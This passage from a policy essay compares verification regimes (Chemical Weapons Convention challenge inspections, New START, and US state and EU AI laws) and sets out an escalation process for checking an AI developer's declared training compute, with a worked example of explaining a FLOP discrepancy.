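Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they have, along with industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation, the OPCW, routinely visit these sites. A state also may not refuse a challenge inspection at any other site. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice. It can dispute the site's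 boundaries and use managed access inside them, but it must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

Because there is so little experience of challenge inspections, the best evidence on refusal comes from a different procedure. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons three years earlier. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the facilities involved. Syria didn't, and in April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation. This didn't make the Syrian government comply, and inspectors reached some of its undeclared sites only after it fell in December 2024.

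Under New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia checked each other's compliance without an outside inspectorate. They exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and could each make up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases. They took disputes to a joint commission, where neither could outvote the other. Both sides paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. The United States responded by withholding its data and revoking Russian inspectors' visas. This response was proportionate, but it left both sides knowing less. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

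Most proposals for AI agreements also include challenge inspections, but they would need a faster timetable than the chemical treaty's. Under that treaty, notice and arguments about boundaries can take up to five days, long enough to erase every log in a data centre and drive away many of the chips. The treaty deals with part of this problem by making the inspected state record all vehicles leaving the site, starting within 12 hours of the team's arrival. An AI agreement could add a requirement to leave machines and logs untouched from the moment of notice. Inspectors would also want evidence the state can't erase, such as hashes it has already handed over.

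### What each arrangement provides

| | What it requires | Who can demand access | Who judges a dispute | What can follow refusal or a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A statement, and an auditor with no defined access | Nobody | The company | Bad publicity |
| California, SB 53 | A statement | Nobody routinely | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
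| New York, RAISE Act | A statement | Nobody routinely | A court, if the Attorney General sues | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A statement; access from 2028 | An auditor the company hires | A court, if the state sues | Civil penalties |
| EU AI Act | A statement and access | The AI Office | The Commission, then the EU's courts | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
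| Chemical Weapons Convention | A statement and access | OPCW inspectors; any member can request a challenge inspection | The member states | Loss of rights, joint sanctions, referral to the UN |
| New START (expired) | A statement and access to declared sites | The other country | Nobody outside the two countries | The other country stops cooperating too |

California's SB 813 is not in the table because it requires nothing of developers.

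### From a question to a sanction

Records and measurements will often disagree for harmless reasons. If every discrepancy led straight to a penalty, honest provers would fight every request, and verifiers would hesitate to mention small problems. A law or treaty can avoid this by fixing a series of steps in advance:

| Step | When the verifier takes it | What the prover has to do | Who decides |
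|---|---|---|---|
| Question | A discrepancy exceeds an agreed margin | Explain it in writing within 10 days | The verifier |
| Further access | The explanation needs evidence | Open the relevant records and let staff answer questions | The verifier |
| Special inspection | The records don't settle the matter, or the prover withholds them | Admit inspectors within two days and leave machines and logs untouched | The verifier, unless a panel finds the request abusive |
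| Finding | The evidence is in, or the prover has refused access | Reply before publication | The verifier |
| Sanction | The claim is false, or the prover has refused access | Correct the problem, pay, or stop the work | A regulator, a court or other states |

The 10-day period comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state 10 days to answer another state's request for clarification. The verifier should skip steps if waiting would let the prover destroy evidence or cause serious harm.

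Suppose a company may not train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It owns 96,000 chips, which by the earlier method could have performed 6.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first half of 2027. It declares 4.7 × 10²⁶, leaving 1.3 × 10²⁶ unaccounted for, which is enough for a forbidden run.

The verifier asks for an explanation. The company replies that 24,000 of the chips arrived on 1 January but stood idle until 27 May because a transformer was late. That would account for

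24,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 146 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

which is nearly the whole gap. A company with a secret training run might say the same thing, so the verifier asks for evidence that somebody else produced. The electricity supplier's meter shows that the hall drew almost no power until 27 May, although 24,000 working chips would need about 31 megawatts. The transformer's manufacturer confirms the late delivery.

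The meter readings rule out undeclared computing in the hall, but the chips could have been running in another building that spring. So the verifier makes a special inspection. The serial numbers in the racks match those in photographs that the installation contractor took in January, and the contractor's staff confirm that nobody moved the chips afterwards. The verifier reports that the company has explained the discrepancy and carries the remaining 0.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP forward to the next period. The verifier also corrects its own formula, which had counted chips from the day they were delivered instead of the day they had power.

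The verifier should adjust its suspicion after each piece of evidence. Suppose 5% of such companies cheat, and a gap this large appears at half of the cheating companies and a tenth of the honest ones. Seeing the gap raises the chance of cheating to 21%. If 95% of honest companies with such an explanation could produce matching meter records, but only 5% of cheating ones could, producing the records lowers the chance to 1.4%. If the company instead refuses to release them, and 80% of cheating companies would refuse but only 10% of honest ones, the chance rises from 21% to 68%, which justifies an inspection but doesn't prove cheating.

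So if a company refuses access, the finding should be that it failed to show its claim was true. The agreement should penalize that failure in itself, heavily enough that the company is better off granting access. The IAEA acted on this principle in 1993, when North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites where inspectors suspected it had hidden nuclear waste. Within two months, the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its agreement and referred it to the UN Security Council, without having to prove what was at the sites. But the Security Council only urged North Korea to cooperate, and the country went on to build nuclear weapons.

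### Could governments abuse a right of access?

Governments have abused inspections before. In 1999, US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked under cover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. Within a country, a government could order inspections of a company whose owner had criticised it, or pass what it learned to a favoured competitor.

The US government's current arrangements show why secrecy makes this worse. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The administration kept the framework for this access confidential. In September, groups from across the political spectrum signed a letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), objecting that the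 framework gave the government power to restrict public access to AI models under rules that outsiders could not see. They accepted that some details might have to stay secret, but wanted the government to publish the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

Published rules would let a company show that an inspector had exceeded them. The EU already has to give reasons for demanding access and may have to defend them in court, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already make a state pay for a challenge inspection if it abused its right to request one. Using private auditors, as Illinois does, keeps officials out of the building but brings back the problem of auditors who depend on their clients. Every safeguard also gives a cheating company another way to delay. The Convention's 12-hour limit on objections is a good compromise, because inspectors can travel while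 its Council decides.

### Could the cost protect large companies from competition?

An audit costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of revenue at a company earning $500 million and 0.025% at one earning $20 billion. The American state laws limit this burden by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from most of their requirements. But a company below that line can train a dangerous model, and SB 53 includes a finding that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

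A fairer rule would base the depth of the audit on the model's risk and fund the audit through a levy based on revenue. Cooley notes that New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws. If such a levy also paid the auditors, companies would no longer directly pay the people who check them.

Large companies could also gain by writing the rules. Under the accord, the six signatories meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the document says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Standards that suit companies with thousands of engineers could then become compulsory for their smaller rivals. California's SB 813 slightly reduces this danger by requiring working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The letter on the federal framework raised the same worry about smaller and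 open-source developers, who may not know which rules the largest companies are following.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason not to write a particular safety test into law, since the test might be useless within a year. The argument is weaker against requiring access, because an auditor can check whether a company did what it said without telling it what to do. Illinois based most of its law on California's but added an auditor.
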